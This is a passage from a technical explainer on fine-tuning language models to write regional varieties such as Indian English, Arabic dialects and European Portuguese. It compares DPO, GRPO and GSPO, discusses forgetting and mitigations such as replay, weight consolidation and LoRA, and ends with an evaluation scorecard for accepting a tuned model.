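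The broad models, trained for comparison, had ordinary fine-tuning on standard English and then preference tuning on all three varieties together. After the same kind of preference tuning, human raters found the single-variety model more dialectal than the broad one in 71% of Indian and 85% of Northern British comparisons, but in 34% of Australian ones, excluding ties. The two kinds of model had different fine-tuning data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting one variety.

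Rule-based counts of Indian English markers stayed near zero through continued pretraining and rose sharply after fine-tuning on dialect answers. The models therefore began to write dialect during fine-tuning. Continued pretraining may still have prepared them for it, but every dialect model went through both stages, so the experiment can't show whether continued pretraining was necessary.

### DPO, GRPO and GSPO

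Painter and colleagues then compared three kinds of preference tuning, each starting from the fine-tuned model.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** used pairs of dialect (preferred) and standard (rejected) answers. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(*p*(dialect) / *p*₀(dialect)) − ln(*p*(standard) / *p*₀(standard))])

where *p* is an answer's probability under the model in training, *p*₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before DPO, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, *p* equals *p*₀, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the dialect answer becomes ten times as probable and the standard one a tenth as probable, the bracket is 4.61. With the study's β of 0.1, the loss is then about 0.49. The model learns whatever distinguishes the two answers, including any mistakes that Multi-VALUE made.

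**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** compared the scores of four answers to each prompt. If the scores are 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.7, so training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. The likelihoods of the first and last answers change the most.

**Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO)** uses the same groups and scores as GRPO. Both methods need to correct for changes in the model after it writes the answers it learns from. GRPO does this by comparing the old and new probabilities of each token separately, while GSPO compares them for the whole answer.

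GRPO and GSPO shared this reward:

*R* = 0.8 × *D* + 0.1 × *C* + 0.1 × *S*

*C* and *S* measure how close the answer's meaning is to a reference answer, using COMET and a comparison of sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). *D* measures dialect features:

*D* = ln(1 + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

Each *p* is a classifier's estimated probability that one eWAVE feature is present. The researchers used 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British English and 38 for Indian English. They put the three components on a common scale before applying the weights.

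Because of the logarithm, each additional feature adds less to *D*. The third adds 0.29, while the eleventh adds only 0.09. But the formula doesn't measure whether the wording is natural or whether a listener would recognise the variety. Painter and colleagues chose the weight of 0.8 because it gave the steadiest reward scores during training, not because speakers preferred the results.

### Why the highest reward did not produce the best dialect

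The human judgements covered only the Llama models. Two raters per variety read answers to 25 casual prompts, such as a question about a good comfort meal. They first compared the model fine-tuned on dialect with the ordinary chat model:

| Variety | Chose the fine-tuned model | Chose the ordinary model | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 36 (84% without ties) | 7 | 7 |
| Northern British | 41 (87%) | 6 | 3 |
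| Australian | 20 (48%) | 22 | 8 |

Fine-tuning clearly changed the default for Indian and Northern British English, at least in the judgment of the four raters. It had no visible effect for Australian English. The prompts named no variety, so Llama without fine-tuning might have done as well if asked for Indian English.

The published agreement figures for this comparison are puzzling. If 36 of the 50 Indian judgements favoured one model, both raters must have chosen it on at least 11 of the 25 prompts, which means at least 44% agreement, but the paper reports 28%. The agreement calculation may have used the answers' positions on the screen instead of the models that produced them, but neither figure is strong evidence.

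GRPO raised the reward but did not improve on fine-tuning alone. Excluding ties, raters preferred the GRPO model to the fine-tuned one in 12 of 22 Indian comparisons, 12 of 32 Northern British ones and 12 of 26 Australian ones. When raters had to pick the most dialectal of the DPO, GRPO and GSPO answers, they chose DPO most often for Indian (50%) and Northern British (52%), and GSPO by a narrow margin for Australian (36%). GRPO came last for all three varieties, both with the raters and with the Phi-4 judge.

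That ranking is weak evidence from people alone, since the two Indian raters agreed on only 12% of prompts in the three-way choice. A separate count of dialect words, spellings and grammar supports it, however. The count does not use the reward's classifier. These are Llama's averages over the three varieties:

| Training | Dialect part of the reward (*D*) | Independent markers per 1,000 tokens |
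|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.537 | 1.51 |
| Then DPO | 1.469 | 1.77 |
| Then GSPO | 1.552 | 1.50 |
| Then GRPO | 1.598 | 1.24 |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. The differences are small, but for Qwen, GRPO also had the highest reward and the fewest independent markers. For Gemma, GSPO had the fewest markers.

Painter and colleagues blame the features used for the reward. eWAVE records which features linguists have found in a variety, but not how strongly people associate them with it. Some features occur in several varieties, and listeners may associate others with a different place. The classifier was also trained on Multi-VALUE's artificial sentences, so GRPO trained the model toward patterns typical of that program's output.

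The formula for *D* also lets a model raise its score by making many features look slightly more likely without writing any of them recognisably. For Indian English, a probability of 0.1 on each of the 38 features adds up to 3.8, nearly as much as four features that are certainly present. The study did not check whether this happened, though it would explain how the reward and the marker count could diverge.

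The raters also seem to have preferred natural wording. Between the GRPO and fine-tuned answers, they tended to choose the one with more contractions, such as *it's*. A developer using this method should therefore add native speakers' preferences to the reward, or at least stop training the model when their ratings of its answers stop improving.

### Rewarding dialect in Arabic

*AMIYA Shared Task* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference tuning had much larger effects in Arabic. Six teams submitted 45 systems for the dialects of five countries. The tests included replying to dialect prompts in the same dialect, responding to English requests for a named dialect, and translation.

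A team from the National University of Singapore first trained Qwen-2.5-7B as a translator. It then built preference pairs with a dialect classifier. When an answer was in the wrong dialect, that answer became the rejected one, and a translation into the right dialect became the preferred one. The team submitted the model both before and after preference tuning, which gives a direct comparison:

| Dialect | ADI2, before → after | Translation from English (chrF++), before → after |
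|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 0.320 → 0.685 | 24.0 → 11.9 |
| Egyptian | 0.006 → 0.560 | 20.6 → 15.8 |
| Palestinian | 0.013 → 0.133 | 22.9 → 15.3 |
| Syrian | 0.006 → 0.362 | 20.2 → 14.0 |
| Saudi | 0.007 → 0.146 | 32.9 → 15.8 |

Preference tuning can evidently overcome a strong default, but here translation got worse for every dialect. ADI2 also relies on dialect classifiers, so a model trained to score well on one classifier may score well on another without sounding right to people. In the human evaluation, some of the competition's systems used dialect words but were less fluent or coherent as a result.

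Other teams limited this trade-off by training for dialect and meaning together. One team combined a loss for answering in dialect with a loss for translating, and found a better balance than with either loss alone. The Maastricht team trained one set of LoRA matrices on dialect text and another on translation, then merged them. Its submission received the highest human ratings.

Robinson and colleagues judged that a team from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had the most effective approach overall. The team compared 12 models, used continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on the most promising ones, and submitted the best three for each dialect.

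### Gervásio and AMALIA

Gervásio-8B and AMALIA are both models of moderate size that developers tuned for European Portuguese. Ferreira and colleagues obtained very different defaults from them on P3B3, where higher scores are more European:

| Model | No variety named | European requested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 | 47.7 |
| Gervásio-8B | 12.7 | 46.6 |
| AMALIA-9B | 91.2 | 95.9 |

Gervásio's tuning left Llama's scores almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that pretraining data and model size are critical. Size made some difference within the Gervásio family, where the 70-billion-parameter version scored 22.8 by default, against 15.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. But size can't explain AMALIA's lead, because AMALIA has only about a billion more parameters than Gervásio-8B.

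The starting models do differ. AMALIA began as EuroLLM-9B. Gervásio-8B began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to its model card, *Gervásio 8B PTPT*, by NLX, a language technology group at the University of Lisbon. Simplício and colleagues asked both starting models for European Portuguese in an earlier version of P3B3 with a different judge. EuroLLM-9B scored 70.5 and Llama 27.8, so AMALIA had a considerable head start.

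AMALIA also had extra pretraining before it learned to answer questions, and the data included text from Portugal's web archive. NLX describes only supervised fine-tuning for Gervásio.

The content of the fine-tuning data may matter as much. AMALIA's mixture had about 565 million tokens labelled as Portuguese, roughly 17.5% of the total, and much of this was conversation with full written answers. Gervásio's data included translated test questions, other mostly multiple-choice tasks, selected Wikipedia articles and proverbs.

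To make the test questions for an older Gervásio model based on Llama 2, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2024) used the translation service DeepL to translate English language-understanding tests into European Portuguese, as they describe in *Advancing Generative AI for Portuguese with Open Decoder Gervásio PT*. Many of these tests ask for a yes or no, or for one of a few labels. The researchers also created some tasks with longer answers, such as writing a question about a passage.

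Short answers are a poor way to teach a variety when the model is trained only to predict the answers, as Gervásio was. Its prompts were part of the input but not of the loss. If a European Portuguese question has 100 tokens and the answer is the single letter B, the model is trained to predict only that letter. Such data can improve test scores, and Gervásio's average on NLX's tests rose from 61.26 to 62.64, but it gives the model little practice in choosing *autocarro* over *ônibus*.

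Pretraining may not explain everything. Llama's score rose from 12.6 to 47.7 when the prompt requested European Portuguese, so it could already write far more of it than it did by default. Fine-tuning that just made this behaviour automatic would have raised Gervásio's default score to around 47. Instead, it stayed at 12.7, which suggests that the tuning data or its format also contributed.

AMALIA's final training stage was DPO on 478,000 preference pairs. In the earlier P3B3 run, with European Portuguese requested, the model scored 91.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 95.9 after DPO. Most of the rise from EuroLLM's 70.5 therefore came before DPO.

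The first version of that DPO data weakened some of the model's abilities in Portuguese, so Simplício and colleagues added 180,000 Portuguese pairs whose rejected answers came from Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen3-8B writes mostly Brazilian Portuguese. If the smaller model does too, the added pairs would have trained the model to prefer European Portuguese as a side effect.

The published results don't show how much the web archive and the conversations each contributed. Fine-tuning an unmodified EuroLLM-9B on AMALIA's fine-tuning data would show how much the extra pretraining added. AMALIA is good evidence that the full training process can change a model's default variety, though the model now tends not to use Brazilian Portuguese when asked.

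### Which stage to train

The right stage depends on what the earlier tests found about the model:

| Finding | Training to try | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the variety well on request, but not by default | Supervised fine-tuning, probably with LoRA | Prompts naming no variety, with full answers in the target one |
| Knows the local forms but often ignores the request | Supervised fine-tuning on contrasting requests | The same prompts answered in each variety |
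| Still leaks after fine-tuning | DPO | Pairs with the same content, one in the right variety and one with typical leaks |
| Lacks much of the vocabulary or grammar | Continued pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning | Authentic text, then conversations |
| Starts well but drifts | Supervised fine-tuning on conversations | Several turns, including recoveries from a wrong reply |

None of these projects compared all the stages on one model and one variety, so the table is partly inference. The case for continued pretraining is the least certain. DiaLLM did not test its dialect fine-tuning without continued pretraining, and the Singapore team got large gains in Egyptian with post-training alone. The team's gains in Palestinian and Saudi were much smaller, possibly because the model lacked knowledge of those dialects or because ADI2 separates neighbouring dialects poorly.

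Supervised fine-tuning is a good first step because it takes much less compute than continued pretraining. Alkhder and colleagues needed about one GPU-hour to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter model. AMALIA used 20,480 GPU-hours for extra pretraining (256 GPUs for 80 hours), 4,864 for fine-tuning and 768 for DPO. A small LoRA run will often show whether the model has already learned enough of the variety for fine-tuning to work. If the model keeps making the same vocabulary errors on new subjects after training on good examples, continued pretraining is easier to justify.

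Reward-based methods such as GRPO make sense only once the developer has a score that tracks native speakers' judgements. Until then, DPO is safer, because people can read the preferred answers before the model learns from them.

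## What fine-tuning for a variety costs

A model that writes better European Portuguese after fine-tuning may write worse Brazilian Portuguese, make more mistakes on reasoning questions or stop following requests for a formal tone. The gain may also shrink on prompts unlike the training data. A developer can detect these problems only by running the same tests on the original model and the tuned one.

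### Other varieties

AMALIA's tuning made it default strongly to European Portuguese, but it has trouble switching to Brazilian. When Ferreira and colleagues asked 20 models for Brazilian Portuguese, AMALIA scored 34.8 on a scale where 0 is fully Brazilian, and the next-highest score was Salamandra-7B's 20.7. Both trained classifiers also rated AMALIA the least Brazilian, though by smaller margins (1.0 point for PeroVaz and 4.1 for PtBrVId).

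AMALIA did respond to the request. With no variety named it scored 91.2, so it moved 56 points towards Brazilian, further than any other model except Gemini-3-Flash. Most models already defaulted to Brazilian and had little distance to cover. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, moved only 2 points. The control range is a fairer comparison:

| Model | Brazilian requested | European requested | Control range |
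|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio-8B | 11.1 | 46.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 47.7 | 37.1 |
| AMALIA-9B | 34.8 | 95.9 | 61.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 9.6 | 88.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3 | 98.0 | 90.7 |

AMALIA has more control over which variety it writes than Gervásio-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, but much less than Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model. P3B3 has no results for EuroLLM-9B, the model AMALIA was built from, so fine-tuning may not be the cause of AMALIA's weak Brazilian Portuguese. But EuroLLM-22B, a larger model from the same family, wrote almost pure Brazilian Portuguese when asked, so fine-tuning probably weakened AMALIA's. This matters little in a model meant for Portugal, but it would matter a great deal to a company that serves both countries.

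Training a new default can also stop a model from following requests for something it can still do. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained open models to write their visible reasoning in Greek. An early version of their Qwen3.6 model was trained only to reason in Greek. When told to reason in English, it did so on none of the 1,000 test items, although it still reasoned in English on 99.3% of questions written in English.

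The researchers then added matching English examples. The new version reasoned in the language of the question, but it followed an explicit instruction to think in English less than half the time. Reinforcement learning raised that rate by only 9.1 percentage points.

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, offer an explanation for this kind of failure. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to translate between English and five other languages, then tested it on pairs missing from the training data, such as German to Czech. On these pairs, fine-tuning reduced the share of output in the right language from 85% to 22%. German input had always been paired with English output in training, so the model could learn to choose the output language from the input and ignore the instruction. Writing the training instructions in the target language raised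 the share to 82%. A model fine-tuned on only European answers could learn a similar shortcut.

The form of the request also affected how well control carried over to new languages. Liu and Niehues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with either plain instructions or language tags. On target languages absent from the training data, the model scored 64.0 on COMET before tuning, 65.3 after tuning with instructions, and 60.9 after tuning with tags. The experiment covered only one small model and tested languages rather than varieties, but it is a reason to prefer plain instructions if users may ask for varieties the model was not trained on.

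To test for lost control, the developer should request every variety the service offers, plus at least one that the tuning data did not contain. For a model tuned on Egyptian Arabic, that could mean requesting Egyptian, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and Moroccan. Scoring each answer separately will show whether a middling average such as AMALIA's comes from answers that mix varieties or from some that are entirely in the wrong variety.

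### New kinds of text

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on about 365,000 examples made from their generated conversations. Accuracy rose from about 30% to about 90% on single-exchange test conversations, but Qwen's accuracy on natural text from the ICE corpus rose only from 38.9% to 58.3%.

The natural text was harder partly because the researchers had removed passages with obvious clues such as *Sydney* or *naira*, the Nigerian currency. Still, 58.3% is far above the 11% expected from random guessing among nine options, so the model did learn something about real varieties, though its score on the generated test greatly overstates how much.

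A model can name a variety or pick a reply from a list without writing anything, so a score of 90% is little evidence of how well it would write Irish English.

Training models to pick replies also made them 16 to 20 points better at naming varieties, but training them to name varieties made them 10.6 points worse, on average, at picking replies. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model can name a variety by spotting a few telltale words, without learning the distinctions needed for a good reply. A developer who wants better writing should therefore train on replies rather than variety labels.

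Qwen learned quickly from the generated data, reaching 47% accuracy at picking replies with 1.2% of the training examples and 93% with 10%. Oh and colleagues take the steady improvement as a sign that the model was learning patterns of dialect rather than memorising examples. If it was partly learning quirks of the pipeline that generated the data, text from a different source would help more than another 100,000 conversations like these.

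They also trained Qwen on one version of the data and tested it on the others. For example, the training data might contain only changes in spelling and vocabulary, while the test data contained grammatical changes. Accuracy rose by an average of 34.3 points for naming varieties and 41.8 for picking replies. But all the versions came from the same pipeline, so the ICE result is better evidence of what to expect with real users.

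A narrow training set can leave gaps. Barmandah reports that the Saudi model still used some MSA, most often in answers to formal prompts, which the training data rarely covered. A model for a bank or a government office would receive many such prompts. A developer can look for these gaps by comparing the gains on two test sets, one that resembles the training data and one that differs from it in subject, tone and length.

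### Answers that become too similar

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make a model's answers repetitive. Barmandah measured this with Self-BLEU, which compares each answer with all the others and ranges from 0 (almost no shared phrasing) to 1 (the same phrasing):

| Model | Self-BLEU | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B before tuning | 0.017 | 0.762 |
| Tuned without a tag | 0.600 | 0.904 |
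| Tuned with a tag | 0.660 | 0.888 |

The rise from 0.017 to 0.66 is very large, and a model trained for 15 passes over a small set of synthetic answers could easily learn stock phrases. Barmandah also observed occasional repetition on short, common prompts.

However, the share of two-word sequences that are unique, shown in the last column, rose after tuning, which normally indicates more varied wording. Self-BLEU should also rise somewhat when a model moves from a mixture of Arabic varieties to one, because its answers will share more common dialect words. Shorter answers can raise both scores, because they contain less repetition and fewer phrases unlike any in the other answers.

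No one has compared the tuned model's Self-BLEU with that of native speakers answering the same prompts. A native-speaker score of 0.6 would mean the model's score is normal, while 0.1 would mean the model is repeating itself. Until someone makes the comparison, the practical check is to read 50 of the model's answers in a row and look for identical openings and closings.

### Reasoning and knowledge

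Painter and colleagues measured general ability at every stage of DiaLLM's training. These are the scores of their broad models, which they tuned on three dialects together, on a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BBH:

| Stage | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70.0 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| After continued pretraining | 55.9 | 45.4 | 41.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 53.7 | 45.6 | 40.3 |
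| Then DPO | 74.2 | 48.0 | 45.4 |
| Then GRPO | 73.0 | 30.7 | 45.4 |
| Then GSPO | 73.0 | 34.1 | 45.5 |

Qwen lost 14 points in continued pretraining, but ended above its original score after preference tuning. The DPO pairs differed only in dialect, so they are unlikely to have taught Qwen to reason. It probably kept that ability throughout, and the earlier stages only changed how it presented its answers.

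Llama's fall to 30.7 under GRPO may have a similar cause, because its scores on two other tests barely changed. It went from 49.3 to 49.2 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and from 27.8 to 28.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Painter and colleagues did not investigate the cause, so a real loss of reasoning ability is also possible.

Some losses lasted through every stage. Qwen's GLUE score fell from 68.4 before tuning to about 64 after each kind of preference tuning, and Gemma's fell from 62.8 to between 51 and 53. The models tuned for a single dialect have GLUE results but no published BBH scores. Llama's GLUE score rose slightly from 52.9 to 54.3 when it was tuned for Indian English and to 54.1 for Northern British English, but fell to 46.3 for Australian English. One general test on one version of a model is therefore not enough to rule out losses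 in other versions.

### When forgetting is a change of format

Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested whether apparent losses were real. Twelve of their Greek models scored an average of 3.0 points below the original model on commonsense questions, but 1.7 points above it when the same questions were asked in a format that restricted the possible answers.

Many of the lost points came from answers that lacked the final line the scoring program looked for. On maths, the released fine-tuned Qwen model scored 83.3% and the original scored 92.9%, but among answers that included the line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. This second comparison could overstate the tuned model's ability if it tends to omit the line on hard questions. On commonsense questions, the same adjustment narrowed the gap from 6.6 points to 4.0.

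A missing line is a fault even if the reasoning above it is correct, because it would break any program that has to read the result. The released Qwen model omitted the line from 24% of answers, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 2.5%. A developer who mistook the problem for lost knowledge might have spent money on more training text instead.

Chance differences between training runs can also look like forgetting. The researchers trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, which controls the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than any difference they had seen between datasets or training methods. They estimate that detecting a real difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, though three runs are too few to estimate the variation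 precisely.

The share of reasoning in Greek stayed the same in all three runs. Variety scores may therefore be steadier than accuracy scores, although this score was already at its maximum.

Evaluators can test a fine-tuned model's general ability by asking the same questions in free-response and multiple-choice formats and counting the answers that the scoring program can't read. A drop in score that appears in both formats is more likely to be a real loss of ability.

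### Québec French

Two studies of Québec French report both gains and losses from continued pretraining. Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, trained three models on 86.6 million tokens of books, articles, forum posts and comments from Québec. These are the changes after six passes through the text, in macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

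| Model | Québec French, average | General French, average | Yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (1.35B) | +4.5 | +3.5 | −18.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.2 | −8.0 | −11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.7 | +13.0 | −2.0 |

The general French average includes the reading questions, so CroissantLLM's improved average hides its worst result, which was on those questions. The researchers suggest that the models lost the ability to answer them because the training text contained no questions and answers.

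CroissantLLM's macro-F1 fell from 50.8 to 32.1. Half of the correct answers are yes and half are no, so random guessing gives about 50 and always giving the same answer gives 33.3. A simpler possible explanation for the drop is that the model had no reading skill to lose, and was guessing before training and giving almost the same answer every time afterwards.

Some gains are equally doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B's score for judging whether film reviews were positive rose from 34.4 to 57.1, but a model that gave every review the more common label would score 34.2. Fine-tuning may have stopped the model from always giving one answer. Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0 on the same reviews before fine-tuning, well above guessing, and 49.8 afterwards. That drop in performance is real, though it could still come from a change in how the model answers.

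Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, ran a more controlled study of nine models, training each on 30 million tokens of text. In the main test, a model chooses the meaning of a Québec expression from ten definitions. Training only on informal text, mostly forum posts, lowered the score in eight of the nine models, and the average drop was 4 points. All nine improved on standard French expressions, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the training had worked.

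Formal text gave better results for almost every model and raised CroissantLLM's score from 27.5 to 35.7. But the two models that started with the highest scores, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, lost 1.4 and 2.2 points even with formal text. Fine-tuning on a small corpus may make a model worse overall if it already handles the variety well.

The benefit came mainly from literature. Without the literary works, CroissantLLM's score on a mixed corpus fell from 33.7 to 28.3, close to where it had started. Removing the Wikipedia articles, which made up twice as much text, barely changed the score. The books date from 1800 to 1960, and the 2026 study suggests that they contain the traditional expressions in the test.

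Both studies test comprehension and neither examines what the models write, so their case against informal text covers only comprehension. A model trained on forum posts might get worse at defining old idioms but better at writing the way people in Montréal write to each other today. A developer of a conversational assistant should test the model's writing before discarding the forum posts.

The 2026 study also found that perplexity was misleading. CroissantLLM had its lowest (best) perplexity on Québec French after training without the literary works, but that mixture also gave it the worst score on expressions of any that left out one genre. Ordinary modern text is easier to predict, so a low perplexity can simply mean that the difficult text was left out.

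### Requests for tone, gender and length

Users ask for other things besides a particular variety. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a million translations between English and Spanish, then tested whether it still followed requests for a formal or informal tone, masculine or feminine forms, and a longer or shorter translation.

After fine-tuning, translation quality rose from 86.0 to 87.0 on COMET, but the average score for following the three kinds of request fell from 71.1 to 32.3. In one example, the prompt asked for a formal translation of a sentence beginning "I am with you there". The original model translated "with you" as the formal *con usted*, while the tuned model used the informal *contigo*.

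Accuracy on formality fell by more than 30 points, to 56.1%. A model that ignores the requested tone would score about 50% if half the prompts ask for a formal tone and half for an informal one. The training translations came with no requests about tone, so the model could do well in training without following such requests.

The experiment did not test variety, but formality is a useful analogy because both kinds of request call for the same content in a different form. The choice between *usted* and *tú* in Spanish resembles the choice between *você* and *tu* in Portuguese. However, a request for European Portuguese affects spelling, vocabulary and grammar throughout an answer, and a model might be more or less likely to lose the ability to follow it than to lose control of formality.

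The Greek models kept their ability to control formality. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave four models up to 46 requests for a formal or informal answer and used a language model to judge the results. Two models improved (from 37 to 43 correct and from 40 to 44), one stayed about the same, and one dropped from 45 to 42. The tests are small, but they make it unlikely that fine-tuning always destroys this ability. About half of the Greek training data consisted of varied instructions and conversations rather than bare translations, which may be why the models kept following requests about tone.

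A developer can test this with pairs of prompts that differ in one request, such as "formal" and "informal", and count how often the answers change as they should. The pairs should cover the requests that matter most to users, because a model that follows requests about length may still ignore requests about tone.

### Ways to limit the damage

**Data mixing**, also called replay, adds examples of the abilities the developer wants to keep. For a European Portuguese model, these could be English questions, Brazilian answers to Brazilian requests, and requests for different tones.

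**Elastic weight consolidation** penalises changes to weights that matter for existing abilities. Training minimises

loss on the new examples + λ × Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ⁰ is its original value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F*ᵢ estimates the weight's importance from its effect on the model's predictions for a sample of general examples. Suppose two weights both change by 0.1 and λ is 1. If their importances are 10 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.001, so training can change the second weight far more freely.

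Selective projection decay pulls groups of weights back towards their original values only when a training step seems to move them in a bad direction.

**Merging** trains one model on the new task and another on general examples, then averages their weights.

Scholz and colleagues compared these methods, among others, on the Spanish translation task. General ability is an average over eight tests of subjects such as maths, coding and reading:

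| Method | General ability | Following requests about translations |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Weight consolidation, general examples | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Weight consolidation, general and request examples | 63.3 | 35.0 |
| Merging | 61.5 | 36.8 |
| Selective projection decay | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| LoRA | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| Mixing in general examples | 60.0 | 34.5 |
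| Mixing in general and request examples | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with requests worded differently from the test | 60.9 | 33.7 |

All the tuned models in the table translated about equally well, with COMET scores between 86.8 and 87.0.

The paper gives two figures for the general ability lost with weight consolidation, each from a different version of the method. Its summary reports a loss of 1.7 points, from 66.8 to 65.1, when the researchers estimated importance from 10,000 general examples. An illustration shows a loss of 3.5 points, to 63.3, for a version that used 800 general examples and 1,600 examples of requests about translations. Neither version kept the ability to follow those requests.

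Scholz and colleagues suggest that translation training hardly affects the weights behind maths or coding, so a mild penalty is enough to hold them in place. The model follows requests about tone while translating, however, so training constantly pushes the weights involved to change. They present this explanation as a hypothesis and did not measure how far individual weights moved. If it is right, variety control is probably at risk too, because fine-tuning on Portuguese answers would also push the weights that a model uses to choose between European and Brazilian forms.

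Mixing in examples of the requests worked far better, but only for the requests it covered. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding 800 gender examples raised accuracy on gender from 17.8% to 77.9% but gave slightly worse results on formality. When the mixed-in examples phrased the requests differently from the test, the average score dropped from 67.0 to 33.7, so the model had mostly learned to respond to particular wordings.

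The obvious precaution for variety control is to phrase the requests in many ways during training and reserve other phrasings for testing. "Answer in European Portuguese", "Write this for readers in Lisbon" and "Use the Portuguese of Portugal" should all have the same effect. Scholz and colleagues leave open whether more varied wording would solve the problem.

Replay had uneven results for Québec French. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim replaced up to half of CroissantLLM's training text with standard French. The score on yes-or-no reading questions rose from 40.8 to 50.1, and the score on Québec expressions stayed at 33.7 despite there being less Québec text. The score on film reviews fell by 7.7 points. The average over four general tasks hid both changes because it barely moved. The reading score only returned to chance level, so replay might have removed a bias towards one answer without restoring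 any comprehension.

Another way to limit forgetting is to use less training data. Liu and Niehues found little forgetting with 12,000 sentences per language pair, more with 120,000 and severe forgetting with 1.2 million. Forgetting was less severe in larger models. A developer can also save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, test each copy and keep the last one before other abilities start to decline.

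### Why LoRA is not a safeguard

A model fine-tuned with LoRA can still lose knowledge or skills it had before. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, but every answer also passes through the added matrices, which can change a layer's output a great deal.

In the Spanish experiment, LoRA halved the loss of general ability, from 11.0 points to 5.5. It barely changed the score on requests about translations, which was 33.2 with LoRA and 32.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and Niehues found about as much forgetting with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. They note that LoRA did reduce forgetting in earlier research where models learned code and maths, and suggest the difference arises because translation requires a smaller change to the model.

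The Québec models also used LoRA. The 2025 study trained less than 1% of the weights, but Llama-3.2-1B's score on film reviews still fell by 21 points.

LoRA makes a bad result easier to undo. As long as the developer has not merged the added matrices into the original weights, removing them restores the original model exactly. An application can also load them only for users who choose the variety and serve everyone else with the original model. This protects Brazilian users from a model tuned for Portugal, but users in Portugal are still affected by any damage the tuning caused.

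### A scorecard for accepting a tuned model

The developer should fill in this scorecard for the original model, using its best prompt, and again for the tuned model with the same test items:

| Test | How to run it | Reason to reject the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Target variety on request | Prompts from a source not used in training, scored against native text | No clear gain over the original with a good prompt |
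| Default variety | The same prompts with no variety named | The default is not the one the developer chose |
| Other varieties on request | The same prompts with each other variety named | Requests for a variety the service offers work less well than before |
| New wordings | Requests phrased in ways absent from the training data | The model follows only the phrasings it was trained on |
| Conversation | At least three turns after one request | The model drifts more than before |
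| Quality | Native speakers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them | Answers are less accurate, fluent or useful |
| General ability | The same questions with free and restricted answers | Scores fall in both formats |
| Usable format | Count answers that a program can't read | The number rises enough to break the application |
| Other instructions | Pairs of prompts that differ only in tone, length or answer language | Changing the request no longer changes the answer |
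| Repetition | Self-BLEU compared with native speakers' answers, plus a reading of 50 answers | Answers are much more alike than those of native speakers |

It is best to decide before training how much loss in other abilities is acceptable, because almost any loss is easy to excuse once the target variety has improved. The answer depends on the use: a translation service might reject a model that has lost control of formality, while a service that answers only in Egyptian Arabic might accept weaker Moroccan Arabic.

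Each row needs its own decision, because averaging can hide a serious loss in one row behind a large gain in another. If a result is close to its limit, retraining the model with a different seed will help show whether the loss is real. With LoRA, this can take little compute.

Gervásio-8B would fail the default-variety row, and AMALIA would pass it easily. A developer who wants a European default, as galisep did, could accept AMALIA if its other results were good enough. A company with customers in both Lisbon and São Paulo should either reject AMALIA or send Brazilian requests to a different model.
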